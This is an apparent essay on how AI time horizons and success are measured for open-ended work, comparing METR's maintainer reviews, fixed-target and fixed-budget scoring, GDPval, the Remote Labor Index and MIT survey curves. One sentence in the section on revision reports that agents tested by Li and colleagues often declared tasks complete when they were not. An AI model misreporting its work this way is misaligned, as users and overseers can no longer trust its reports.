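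METR also slipped in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. These changes had all passed review once, so this figure gives a sense of how unpredictable acceptance is. The disagreement with the original decisions isn't purely random, since a project's standards may have changed in the meantime and the maintainers lacked some of the automatic checks they normally use.

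On average, the AI models' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their score on the automated tests. This figure is adjusted for the human result. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, METR divides by 68% and reports 50%. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of AI attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, which is plausible but hard to check.

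Besides accepting or rejecting each change, the maintainers estimated what percentage of the way it was to being acceptable. The human changes averaged 90%. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, but would have passed about 85% if the required level had been 80%. Many rejections must therefore have been over small problems. METR found that the gap between the maintainers' judgments of AI changes and the automated test results was similar at this lower level.

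Much of the gap arises because the tests check whether a program behaves correctly, while maintainers also care whether the code is concise and follows the project's conventions. Some rejected changes had more basic faults that the tests missed, such as breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. Who reviews the work also matters, but the study can't isolate that effect. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where only one maintainer reviewed the changes. That maintainer may be strict, the project may have high standards, or the AI models may have done worse work there.

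These results are relevant to reports and designs because those also have requirements that a computer can check. A program can confirm that a market report has the requested sections, stays under 20 pages and cites sources that exist. Such checks cover even less of what a client wants than software tests cover of what a maintainer wants, so the gap could well be wider for prose. It could also be narrower, since a maintainer may work with code for years and a client may read a report once. The 68% figure applies more directly, because if experienced people with shared conventions and working tests reject a third of the work their own projects had accepted, a single client's verdict on a report is weak evidence of its quality.

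In one respect, the comparison is harsher than ordinary work, because each AI system had one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments and revise. Under METR's rule, a report returned with a request to shorten the introduction has failed, although the change may take only ten minutes. For this reason, METR doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, meaning the task length at which a model would succeed 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the horizons were 39 minutes and two minutes. The exact values are uncertain because METR had to extrapolate from the narrow range of task lengths in SWE-bench Verified. METR considers the large gap between the test-based and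 maintainer-based horizons robust, but it couldn't tell whether horizons grow more slowly when maintainers judge the work.

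## Ways to define success and duration

After choosing a judge, researchers still have to decide what level of quality to pair with what length of time, and that choice can change whether the same piece of AI work counts as a success.

Suppose a city council wants a ten-page report on whether to charge drivers for entering the center, and one judge marks every version from 0 to 100. After t hours, the careful analyst from the earlier examples has reached a quality of 100(1 − e^(−0.25t)), and the quick analyst 85(1 − e^(−0.5t)). An AI system that has been running for s hours has reached:

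A(s) = 90(1 − e^(−2s))

The AI system reaches 57 in half an hour and 78 in an hour, much faster than either person, and then levels off at 90. With enough time, only the careful analyst would overtake it.

### Setting the quality and recording the time

Researchers can set a target score and record how long each worker takes to reach it. If the target is 80, the careful analyst needs 6.4 hours, the quick one 5.7 and the AI system 1.1, so the AI system is about six times as fast as the careful analyst. If the target is 95, the careful analyst needs 12 hours and the AI system never reaches it.

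People who compare optimization programs face the same choice. These programs search for the inputs that give a mathematical function its lowest value, and they can often keep finding slightly lower ones. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue firmly for fixed targets in *COCO*, a guide to scoring programs on the COCO benchmarking platform. They object that results from fixed budgets are hard to interpret, because nobody can say in general how much harder it is to reach a value half as large, whereas it is clear what reaching the same target ten times faster means. Marks for reports have the same weakness, since a council can't do much with scores of 80 and 60 but can judge the value of a day saved.

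Hansen and colleagues also set many targets for each function. A run reaches the easy targets early and the hard ones late, so it gives a separate time for each. They count every combination of function and target as a separate problem. Counted this way, the council's report is several tasks, each with its own target and human time. Researchers could collect these times by saving an analyst's draft every hour and having judges mark the drafts in random order.

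If a program never reaches a target, we know only that the time needed is at least as long as the program ran. Hansen and colleagues handle this by simulating restarts. They pick past runs at random until they get a successful one, then add up the times of all the runs they picked. In the earlier example, two people finish a task in two and four hours and a third gives up after eight. A success takes three hours on average, and there is one failure for every two successes, so the expected total is 3 + 8/2, or seven hours. METR's method, which drops the failure, gives 2.8 hours. An employer would pay for seven hours on average if someone new started from scratch after every failure.

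A fixed target score is harder to use for a report than for an optimization program, because the program can calculate its score at every step, while an analyst can't tell when a draft has reached a score of 80. If analysts are told to stop when the report is "good," some will stop too early and others will polish it for another day. Marking saved drafts afterward shows when the work became good enough, which may be long before its author would feel safe handing it in.

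Researchers also have to choose a target, and they can avoid an arbitrary number by using a level that a person or program reached in a known time. Hansen and colleagues describe a method in which the researcher picks a time budget, then sets the target at a level that a reference program takes slightly longer than that to reach. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) does something similar with people. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model further, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

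*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended machine learning problems, using the weaker competitor's final score as the target. Each person or model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI coder did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. If an expert had the lower final score and took all 40 hours to reach it, and a model first reached that score after 20 hours, the model's compute multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37) against the best expert attempt on each problem.

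That figure refers to processor time, not working hours or money. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly salary, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Anyone who sets a fixed target still has to say which resource they are counting.

The multiplier also becomes less informative once a model beats the expert, because a direct comparison then measures only how soon the model passed the expert's best score, not how much it improved afterward. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with another AI model, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result into expert units. The conversion rate between reference points varied up to ninefold across problems, so the result depends a good deal on which problems they chose.

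### Setting the time and comparing the quality

Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the same attempts at a fixed budget of 40 hours. Opus 5.5's results were only 1.14 times as good as the best expert's, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1. The trends differ even more. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the ratio of final scores has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration.

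Both trends can be right, because when work is improving slowly, a small lead in quality corresponds to a large lead in time. Raising the careful analyst's report from 80 to 91 makes it 1.14 times as good but takes 1.5 times as long, and the time ratio is larger when the curve is flatter. A claim about how fast AI is improving on open-ended work means little unless the reader knows whether the rate refers to time or quality.

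When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every attempt off after five hours, the models ranked in nearly the same order as after 40 hours. The time limit could still affect the order in other comparisons, since a model whose work is worse early on can overtake another later.

Richard Ngo's 2023 proposal, of which the one-month AGI is an example, uses a fixed time budget. It defines a t-AGI as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t. The tasks do not need an endpoint, because the experts hand in whatever they have when the time is up and a judge only has to decide which output is better. Ngo could therefore include writing insightful essays among the tasks a one-day AGI would have to do better than people, although an essay has no natural completion time.

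The careful analyst's report is worth 86 after eight hours and 98 after 16. The AI system's two-hour report is worth 88, which is more than the eight-hour version but less than the 16-hour one. One report wouldn't make the system an eight-hour AGI, because Ngo's definition requires it to beat most experts on most tasks. That requirement also hides a lot of variation, since the same system might beat people who have a week for a software task and lose to people who have five minutes to operate a computer by sight.

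A short limit can make the comparison too easy for the AI system. In half an hour, the careful analyst reaches a quality of only 12. The AI system wins with 57, but the council wouldn't accept either report. A win at time t shows only that the AI's work is better than what a person can do in that time, and both may be useless.

Ngo deliberately put no limit on the AI system's own time. Researchers can instead give people and AI systems the same amount of money. METR (2026) proposed finding the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI system, called the system's expenditure horizon. Suppose the careful analyst costs $50 an hour and the AI system $10. For any budget below about $460, the AI system writes the better report. Above that, the analyst does, because $460 pays for the 9.2 hours the analyst needs to reach the AI system's ceiling of 90. If the analyst's pay doubled,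 the expenditure horizon would double to about $920, even though neither the analyst's nor the AI system's performance had changed.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labor. According to The Decoder, some AI models had expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 for the total human effort. None of those models was newer than Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. More recent models may have no crossing point. On four of the TasteVal problems, Opus 5.5 did better than people for less money throughout the range Jaffe and Sherburn observed, so they could not give it an expenditure horizon.

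### Turning a score into a pass

Kwa and colleagues turned continuous scores into passes and failures in two ways. For HCAST tasks, they fixed a target and timed people. For RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, they used a budget to produce the target, as Hansen and colleagues did, and set the pass mark at people's average score after about eight hours.

The two rules can give different human times for the same work. Suppose three people each spend eight hours on the council's report. The careful analyst scores 86, the quick one scores 83, and a third person, who works half as fast as the careful analyst, scores 63. The average is just under 78, so under the RE-Bench rule the report is an eight-hour task with that average as its pass mark.

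If 78 had been an HCAST target, the slowest person would have counted as a failure and been excluded from the average. The other two passed that level after 6.0 and 4.9 hours, a geometric mean of 5.4 hours. The same people, report and pass mark therefore give a human time of 8 hours or 5.4 hours, depending on the rule. RE-Bench was a small part of METR's 2025 suite but supplied half of the tasks lasting eight hours or more, so the choice of rule mattered most for the strongest models.

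Using a pass mark can also mean that one piece of work passes and a nearly identical one fails. The AI system's one-hour report scores 77.8 and just passes. The version from a minute earlier would fail, though no reader could tell the two apart.

Jaffe and Sherburn considered using a time horizon for TasteVal and decided against it. One reason was that problems with continuous scores have no natural pass mark. They would also have needed experts' results on tasks ranging from easy to hard, whereas their multiplier needs human results at only one level.

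### Matching work that someone has delivered

A professional's finished work can set the quality target, and the hours the professional spent on it can serve as the human completion time. Nobody then has to write a rubric or guess how good a report should be.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, collected such work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied realistic requests and the work they had produced for them, such as slide decks, spreadsheets or design files. Other people in the same occupation compared this work with an AI model's version, without being told which was which. Across 220 tasks, the best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time. Each comparison took the graders more than an hour on average, and they agreed with one another 71% of the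 time.

Removing the labels didn't always hide the author. Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader with strong views about AI could have let such clues affect their grades.

A GDPval score of around 50% means that the AI's work is roughly level with a professional's, not that half of it is unusable. Although the tasks take a professional seven hours on average, the score doesn't imply a seven-hour time horizon, because a time horizon is based on success against a fixed target. A competent person with enough time should nearly always reach a fixed target, but in GDPval a second professional exactly as good as the first would win only half of the comparisons that weren't ties. Because ties count in the AI's favor, equally good work would score slightly above 50%. If graders declared a tie in 10% of comparisons, for example, it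 would score 55%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test of acceptability. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers and covered fields including architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. An AI agent succeeded only if its work satisfied the brief at least as well as the human version and "a reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The rubrics in *FigmaEval* only had to help AI judges compare designs, not establish whether a design was acceptable.

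In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2% of the total value. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a project, far more often than the graders in GDPval agreed. But almost all the work failed, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. When evaluators compared two AI deliverables and could rate either one better or call them equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work improved. At a success rate of 41.3%, random verdicts would match only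 about half the time, so a new measurement of agreement would be much more informative.

The evaluators took an average of 11 minutes to decide whether each piece of work was acceptable, while half the projects had taken a freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Eleven minutes is long enough to notice the kinds of faults that early agents produced, such as a missing file or an eight-second video that should have lasted eight minutes. It may not be long enough to find a wrong assumption deep in a financial model.

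GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have weaker evidence for their human times than METR, which timed people's attempts. GDPval uses experts' estimates, and the Remote Labor Index uses hours that freelancers reported themselves. A more basic problem is that even an accurately recorded time depends on when one person decided to stop.

Under the earlier stopping rule, the careful analyst hands in a report that scores 80 or 90 for quality, depending on how much each point is worth. The AI system's two-hour report, which scores 88, would succeed against the 80-point report and fail against the 90-point one, even though the request and the analyst are the same.

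A longer human time doesn't guarantee a harder standard. In the same example, someone half as fast spent 7.3 hours on a report worth 60, which the AI system would match in 33 minutes. The careful analyst spent 6.4 hours on a report worth 80, which the system would need 66 minutes to match. If a benchmark contained both reports, the task that took the human longer would be easier for AI. Having several professionals do each task would expose such differences, but it would lose much of the convenience of using existing work.

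### Human-equivalent time

Another measure is the human-equivalent time of an AI system's output, which is how long a person would need to produce something equally good. The person may write a completely different report, whereas for changes to Codex, Epoch AI estimated how long an engineer would need to reproduce exactly the same change.

To find the human-equivalent time of the council's report, set the careful analyst's quality after t hours equal to the AI system's quality after s hours, and solve for t:

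100(1 − e^(−0.25t)) = 90(1 − e^(−2s))

t = −4 · ln(0.1 + 0.9e^(−2s))

The same calculation for the quick analyst gives the last column of the table.

| AI system's running time | Quality | Careful analyst's time | Quick analyst's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 57 | 3.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 78 | 6.0 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 2 hours | 88 | 8.6 hours | none |
| 4 hours | 90 | 9.2 hours | none |

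The amount of human work an AI system replaces depends heavily on how long the system runs. Half an hour of running time replaces 3.4 hours of the careful analyst's work, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Four hours replace only 9.2 hours, a ratio of about two to one, and running the system for a week would add almost nothing. A claim that an AI system "does a day's work" on open-ended tasks is therefore incomplete without the system's running time or cost.

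The two-hour report, worth 88, has no human-equivalent time for the quick analyst, who never gets beyond 85. Recording a very large number would be wrong, because the quick analyst couldn't reach 88 even in a year. The careful analyst can reach it in a little over a day. For a group, researchers can still give a median if more than half of the people eventually reach the AI system's level. Otherwise, they can report only the share who reached it and how long those people took.

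TasteVal contains real cases of both kinds, measured in processor time instead of working time. The best experts needed an estimated 7% of the 40-hour computing budget of OpenAI's o1 to match its final score, so the human equivalent of o1's full attempt was about three hours of experiments. Opus 5.5 finished above the best experts on average, so they never matched it within their 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore reverse the comparison for strong models and ask how quickly the model matched the expert.

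Small errors in marking can also make human-equivalent time very uncertain. If the judge gives an AI report 80 but could easily have given it 77 or 83, the equivalent time for the quick analyst could be anywhere from 4.7 to 7.5 hours, and a score of 86 would have no equivalent time for that analyst. For good AI work, a range such as "more than eight hours" may be the most precise answer the data can support.

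Researchers could estimate human-equivalent time without drawing a full quality curve. They could randomly assign people to write the council's report in four, eight or 16 hours, then have judges compare each version with the AI system's without knowing who wrote it. If most judges prefer the AI's report to the four-hour versions, narrowly prefer it to the eight-hour versions and prefer the 16-hour versions to it, the human-equivalent time is a little over eight hours. Researchers could use the same comparisons to answer Ngo's question for three values of t. Because the researchers set the times, the result wouldn't depend on how much each writer cared about the report, unlike results from benchmarks that use delivered work.

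The main obstacle is the working time required. Ten writers at each of the three limits would need a total of 280 hours for this one report, about a ninth of all the human working time in METR's 2025 paper.

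## What a logistic curve means when success is a matter of degree

It costs much less to have experienced workers rate AI answers and estimate how long each task would take a person than to time people doing the work. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected 60,845 such ratings and fitted METR-style success curves to them (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*). The curves are so flat that time horizons calculated from them mean very little, although the success rates are informative.

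### What the workers rated

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4 picked out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned them into scenarios of about 150 words, each meant to contain all the information needed. The study covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios. For each scenario, five of 41 AI models each wrote an answer of up to 700 words. The 41 models were released between June 2023 and August 2025.

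The raters lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Nobody told them that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9, as a manager would judge it. A 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than that. The raters also reported how long the task would take a person. The median was 2.75 hours, and a tenth of the times exceeded 25 hours.

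Mertens and colleagues wanted to know how progress arrives. If success falls steeply with task length, a better model suddenly succeeds at tasks that used to be out of reach, which they call a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, better models improve a little on tasks of every length, like a rising tide. They fitted one curve for each pass mark, with human time T in minutes:

minimally sufficient (7 or more): log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(T)

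average worker (8 or more): log-odds of success = 0.57 − 0.26 · log₁₀(T)

superior (9): log-odds of success = −0.52 − 0.21 · log₁₀(T)

The slopes here are per tenfold increase in human time, which makes them about 3.3 times as large as slopes per doubling. A slope of 0.27 per tenfold is 0.08 per doubling, whereas the slopes for METR's models average about 0.6 per doubling, or 2.0 per tenfold. Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data and got 1.08 per tenfold. They describe this check only briefly, but a single curve for weak and strong models together would be flatter than METR's separate curves, which may explain the lower figure. The MIT curves are much flatter than either estimate for METR's data.

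### Three pass marks, three horizons

For minimally sufficient answers, the log-odds reach 0 when log₁₀(T) = 1.02/0.27, or 3.78, so the 50% time horizon is about 6,000 minutes. The other two curves give very different results:

| Pass mark | 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 100 hours | 63% | 57% |
| Average worker | 2.6 hours | 53% | 46% |
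| Superior | 0.2 seconds | 29% | 25% |

The horizon of 0.2 seconds doesn't describe any real task. It lies far outside the data, since 98% of the tasks took between about six minutes and five days. But the success rates in the same row are sensible. Workers thought the AI answer was better than an average colleague's about 29% of the time on one-hour tasks, and slightly less often on longer ones.

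The horizons are unstable because the curve is nearly flat, so a small shift up or down moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way. If the log-odds rise by d and the slope is b per tenfold increase in completion time, the horizon is multiplied by 10^(d/b). With a slope of 0.27, raising the log-odds by 0.1, or about 2.5 percentage points, more than doubles the horizon. Requiring 60% success instead of 50% cuts the horizon for minimally sufficient answers from 100 hours to about three.

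A small change in the survey can shift the estimated horizon a lot. Raters saw the five answers in a fixed order until 4 February and in random order after that. The curve for the early ratings gives a horizon of 30 hours and the curve for the later ones gives 165 hours, though both put success on one-hour tasks at 63%.

A 50% horizon also depends on which kind of curve researchers fit. METR fitted about a dozen reasonable alternatives to Claude Opus 4.6's results, and the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Success in that data falls clearly as tasks get longer, and the estimates could vary more if the decline were flatter.

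### Trends and stricter judges

The slope also affects how fast the horizon grows. Among the best models of each period, the log-odds of a minimally sufficient answer rose by 0.41 a year, and the slope was 0.31 per tenfold increase in human completion time. The horizon therefore grows by a factor of 10^(0.41/0.31), or about 21, each year, which means it doubles every 2.7 months. With the same yearly gain in log-odds, it would double every nine and a half months if the slope were 1.08, and every year and a half if it were 2.0.

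Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to a little over 70%. Over the same period, the 50% horizon estimated from the fitted curve rose from about 31 hours to about 1,400 hours, more than eight months of full-time work. The survey did not collect a useful number of ratings for tasks anywhere near that long. Mertens and colleagues note that when the curve is almost flat, a tiny upward shift produces a very short doubling time even though hardly any more work gets done, so they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

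The pass mark at which progress looks fastest can depend on whether we measure horizons or failure rates. Horizons doubled every 2.7 months for minimally sufficient answers, every 2.4 months for average ones and every 1.6 months for superior ones. But the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve at the lowest pass mark and 3.2 to 4.5 years at the highest. The log-odds of success were roughly 0.4 higher for the 2025 models than for the older ones at all three pass marks. Horizons doubled faster for superior answers largely because the curve is flatter, and the failure rate halved more slowly largely because it is still high.

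A stricter judge has the same effect as a weaker model. Suppose a new judge lowers the log-odds of every answer by 0.5, which is modest compared with the differences in severity between trained essay raters. With a slope of 0.27, the horizon falls by a factor of about 70, from 100 hours to less than an hour and a half. Success on one-hour tasks falls from 63% to 51%, which is noticeable but easier to interpret. With a slope of 1.08, the horizon falls by a factor of about three.

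### When the relationship is too weak

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* leaves a field out of its main analysis if more than half the models have slopes below 0.25 per doubling of task length, or 0.83 per tenfold increase. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only 28%. The slope in the MIT study is 0.08 per doubling, about a third of METR's minimum. The steepest slope among the study's 22 occupation groups is 0.12, for personal care and service.

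Questions about videos failed METR's test too. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although the questions about long videos are often no longer than the questions about short ones. METR also found that the price of freelance programming jobs did little to predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed at them. METR suggests that just reporting the success rate may be more informative in such fields.

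For some occupations, the MIT data don't give a usable horizon. The slope for legal work was slightly positive, so the fitted success rate never drops to 50% as tasks get longer, though the estimate is too uncertain to show that longer legal tasks are easier. For construction and extraction, success averaged 68% and the slope was −0.04. Taken literally, that puts the horizon at about 10¹⁹ times the length of a typical task, far longer than the age of the universe.

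Records of how people use AI give a somewhat steeper curve. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) covers about a million conversations from Anthropic's chat service and another million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks that take people less than an hour to about 45% on those that take five hours or more, and the fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. Success fell much more slowly in the chat data, where extending the line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours.

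Most of these exchanges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks. The three figures are compatible. On a curve as flat as the MIT one, a difference of five percentage points would move a horizon from 3.5 hours to 19. Anthropic (2026) also notes that people bring Claude tasks they expect it to manage, and that in a chat they can split up the work and correct mistakes. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person, so errors in either affect the curve too.

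### Why the MIT curve might be flat

The flat slope could come from the way the study measured success and time, or from the work itself.

**Missing short tasks.** The MIT survey has hardly any tasks like METR's shortest, which good models almost always complete. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed only from 1.08 to 0.99. Very short tasks can even flatten a curve if a model occasionally fails them. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

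Pooling models doesn't seem to explain why the curve is flat. Averaging a strong model's curve with a weak one's does give a flatter curve than either, so Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model. Few of these were steeper than the pooled curve. Comparing tasks only within the same occupation made the slope even flatter, at 0.17.

**The word limit.** If long tasks need long answers, a 700-word limit should hurt the AI most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. Most answers stayed well below the limit anyway. The format may matter in a different way. Raters estimated that tasks in architecture and engineering took people 21 hours on average, but the AI got a paragraph or two of instructions and returned about a page of text, as it did for a half-hour task. The hours may include site visits, calculations or meetings that the answer only had to describe. If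 so, the AI's part of the work would hardly grow with human time, much as questions about long videos are no longer than questions about short ones.

If a rater reports ten hours for a task that takes two, the task ends up in the wrong place on the graph, and many such errors flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues ran a simulation and concluded that half the times would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 or more to reduce the slope from 1.08 to 0.27, which they consider implausible.

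That figure is probably too high. The simulation treats the reported times as the true ones and adds errors to them. But if the reports already contain errors, the true times vary less than the reported ones, and this matters because the slope shrinks roughly as follows:

measured slope ≈ true slope × (variance of true log times / variance of reported log times)

Errors in the reported times would have to make up three-quarters of the variance in those times to flatten the curve fourfold. Given how widely the times vary, half of them would have to be wrong by a factor of at least about 2.4. METR found that 80% of its estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the truth, which implies a typical error of about a factor of two. Errors of that size would roughly halve the MIT slope. They would flatten METR's curve much less, because its tasks range from seconds to many hours.

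Random mistakes in pass-or-fail ratings flatten a curve because they pull every success rate toward the middle, although Mertens and colleagues think that noise in the ratings is unlikely to bias their results much. If each rater misjudged a random quarter of the answers, two raters would agree 62.5% of the time, almost exactly how often Peng and colleagues' designers agreed about app screens. Mistakes at that rate would also cut the slope roughly in half. Errors in times and ratings could thus explain the whole difference between 1.08 and 0.27, but not the larger gap between 0.27 and METR's 2.0.

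The flat slope could also be a real feature of open-ended work. A report may take 20 hours because there is a lot to read, not because any part is difficult, and a client may accept many different versions. But computing occupations, which are the closest to METR's software tasks, have a slope of 0.29 in the MIT data, almost the same as all occupations together. If open-endedness were the main cause of the flat slope, computing should have had a steeper one. More of the difference probably comes from the short written answers and from the way people judged and timed them. Putting METR's software tasks, which have measured times, through the same survey would test this.

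### Steps and fatal errors

One way to explain why success falls with task length is that a long task has more steps that can go wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple version in 2025. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. If the risk is the same for every minute of human time, an agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount:

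chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of four hours succeeds on 84% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks.

The MIT results don't fit a constant risk. If 63% of answers are good enough on one-hour tasks, a constant risk would leave about 1% good enough on ten-hour tasks, but the fitted curve gives 57%. Near the 50% mark, a constant risk implies a slope of about 3.2 per tenfold increase in task length, which is steeper than METR's average and 12 times as steep as the MIT curve.

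Mertens and colleagues use a more flexible version. A task has N critical steps, and a model completes B steps before its first fatal mistake. It succeeds if B is at least N. They assume that N grows as T^γ, so γ measures how quickly longer tasks add critical steps, and that log₁₀(B) follows a logistic distribution with spread σ. This gives the usual success curve, with slope γ/σ. A flat curve could therefore mean that longer tasks add few critical steps (a small γ) or that B varies a lot between attempts (a large σ), and we can't tell which from the slope alone. Mertens and colleagues stress that their results don't depend on this interpretation.

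Ord has since dropped the assumption of constant risk. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explains that new analysis of METR's data persuaded him that the risk of failure falls as a task continues, so agents do better on tasks beyond their horizon than he had predicted, and worse on shorter ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a success curve across different tasks can't show that the risk falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of 100 hours. Success falls from 75% on one-hour tasks to 47% on ten-hour tasks, and then only to 44% on 20-hour tasks. The risk is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because, by ten hours, the agent has failed nearly all the tasks with the short half-life, and most of the remaining risk comes from the others, where it is low.

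Differences between tasks seem to matter a great deal. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if an AI's repeated attempts at each of METR's tasks differed only by luck, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. An agent usually either can do a task or can't, which fits badly with the idea that it fails because of a random slip.

The number of steps also predicts failure less well than the theory requires. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, found that agents took more steps on tasks that people expected to take longer. But 44.4% of the tasks that people found easy were hard for the agents, often because seeing and operating the screen was demanding.

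The idea of a first fatal error is least convincing for work that can be revised, such as a draft. A wrong figure written in the second hour of a report does no harm if the writer corrects it in the fifth, because only the errors left at the end matter.

Suppose an agent makes one serious error every ten hours on average, and finds and fixes each one after another five hours on average. The report passes if no serious error remains. With independent errors, the chance of passing after t hours is e^(−0.5(1 − e^(−0.2t))), compared with e^(−0.1t) if the agent never fixes anything:

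| Length of the task | Errors never fixed | Errors fixed after five hours on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 91% |
| 10 hours | 37% | 65% |
| 40 hours | 2% | 61% |

With revision, the curve levels off at about 61%, because the agent eventually fixes errors as fast as it makes them. Its success rate never drops to 50%, however long the task. An agent that fixed errors a little more slowly could have a 50% horizon of 20 or 30 hours, so a small difference in how well agents check their work would look like an enormous difference in ability.

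Revision has limits. An analyst who forgot to ask the most important question in an interview may not get a second interview. An agent also has to notice an error before it can fix it, and the agents that Li and colleagues tested often declared a task complete when it wasn't. Revision can't explain the flat MIT curve either, because each model gave a single short answer that it couldn't revise. The chat data in the Anthropic report are a better example of where revision might have helped. Success fell more slowly in the chats than in the API data, where Claude had only one turn, although the choice of tasks also differed.

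Open-ended work can also fail without containing an error. A market report may be accurate but too shallow to be worth buying. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* interprets the curve in a way that fits such failures better, because it treats each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task, like a game between two rated chess players. In the simplest version, an agent with a horizon of h beats a task of length t with a probability of h/(h + t), so a four-hour agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. This gives a slope of 2.3 per tenfold increase in task length, close to METR's average, without assuming that tasks are chains of steps. The model would still need an addition to explain why human time has so little effect on success in the MIT data.

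### Five questions about a horizon

Nguyen and Fithian let p(t) be an AI's average success rate on the tasks in a defined collection that take a person time t. They define the AI's time horizon for a success rate q as the time at which p(t) equals q. This requires p(t) to fall steadily as t increases. If p(t) stays level, many task lengths may share the same success rate, and if it rises and falls, the AI may have several horizons or none.

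They found the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes by replacing METR's straight line with a flexible curve, fitted to results from 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly straight elsewhere, and by every measure they tried, it predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch doesn't explain the MIT curve, because most of the MIT tasks took one to ten hours.

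Nguyen and Fithian say that a horizon measures ability only if the answer to each of five questions is yes. They assume a yes to the first three and test the last two. For essays, we can't safely answer yes to any of the five.

1. **Are the tasks representative of real work?** The essays with the best measured times come from exams, where people write from memory for an hour or less. The MIT scenarios cover far more kinds of work but leave out anything that needs files, colleagues or follow-up questions.
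2. **Is one number enough for a task's difficulty, and one for an AI's ability?** If one AI is better at depth and another at clarity, their order depends on the reader.
3. **Does the human time have an objective meaning, and is it measured well?** An hour-long exam essay takes an hour because the examiner said so. Outside exams, two essays labeled "four hours" may have had to meet quite different quality targets.
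4. **Does human time predict success?** It does for software. In the MIT data, a tenfold increase in time lowers success by only six or seven percentage points.
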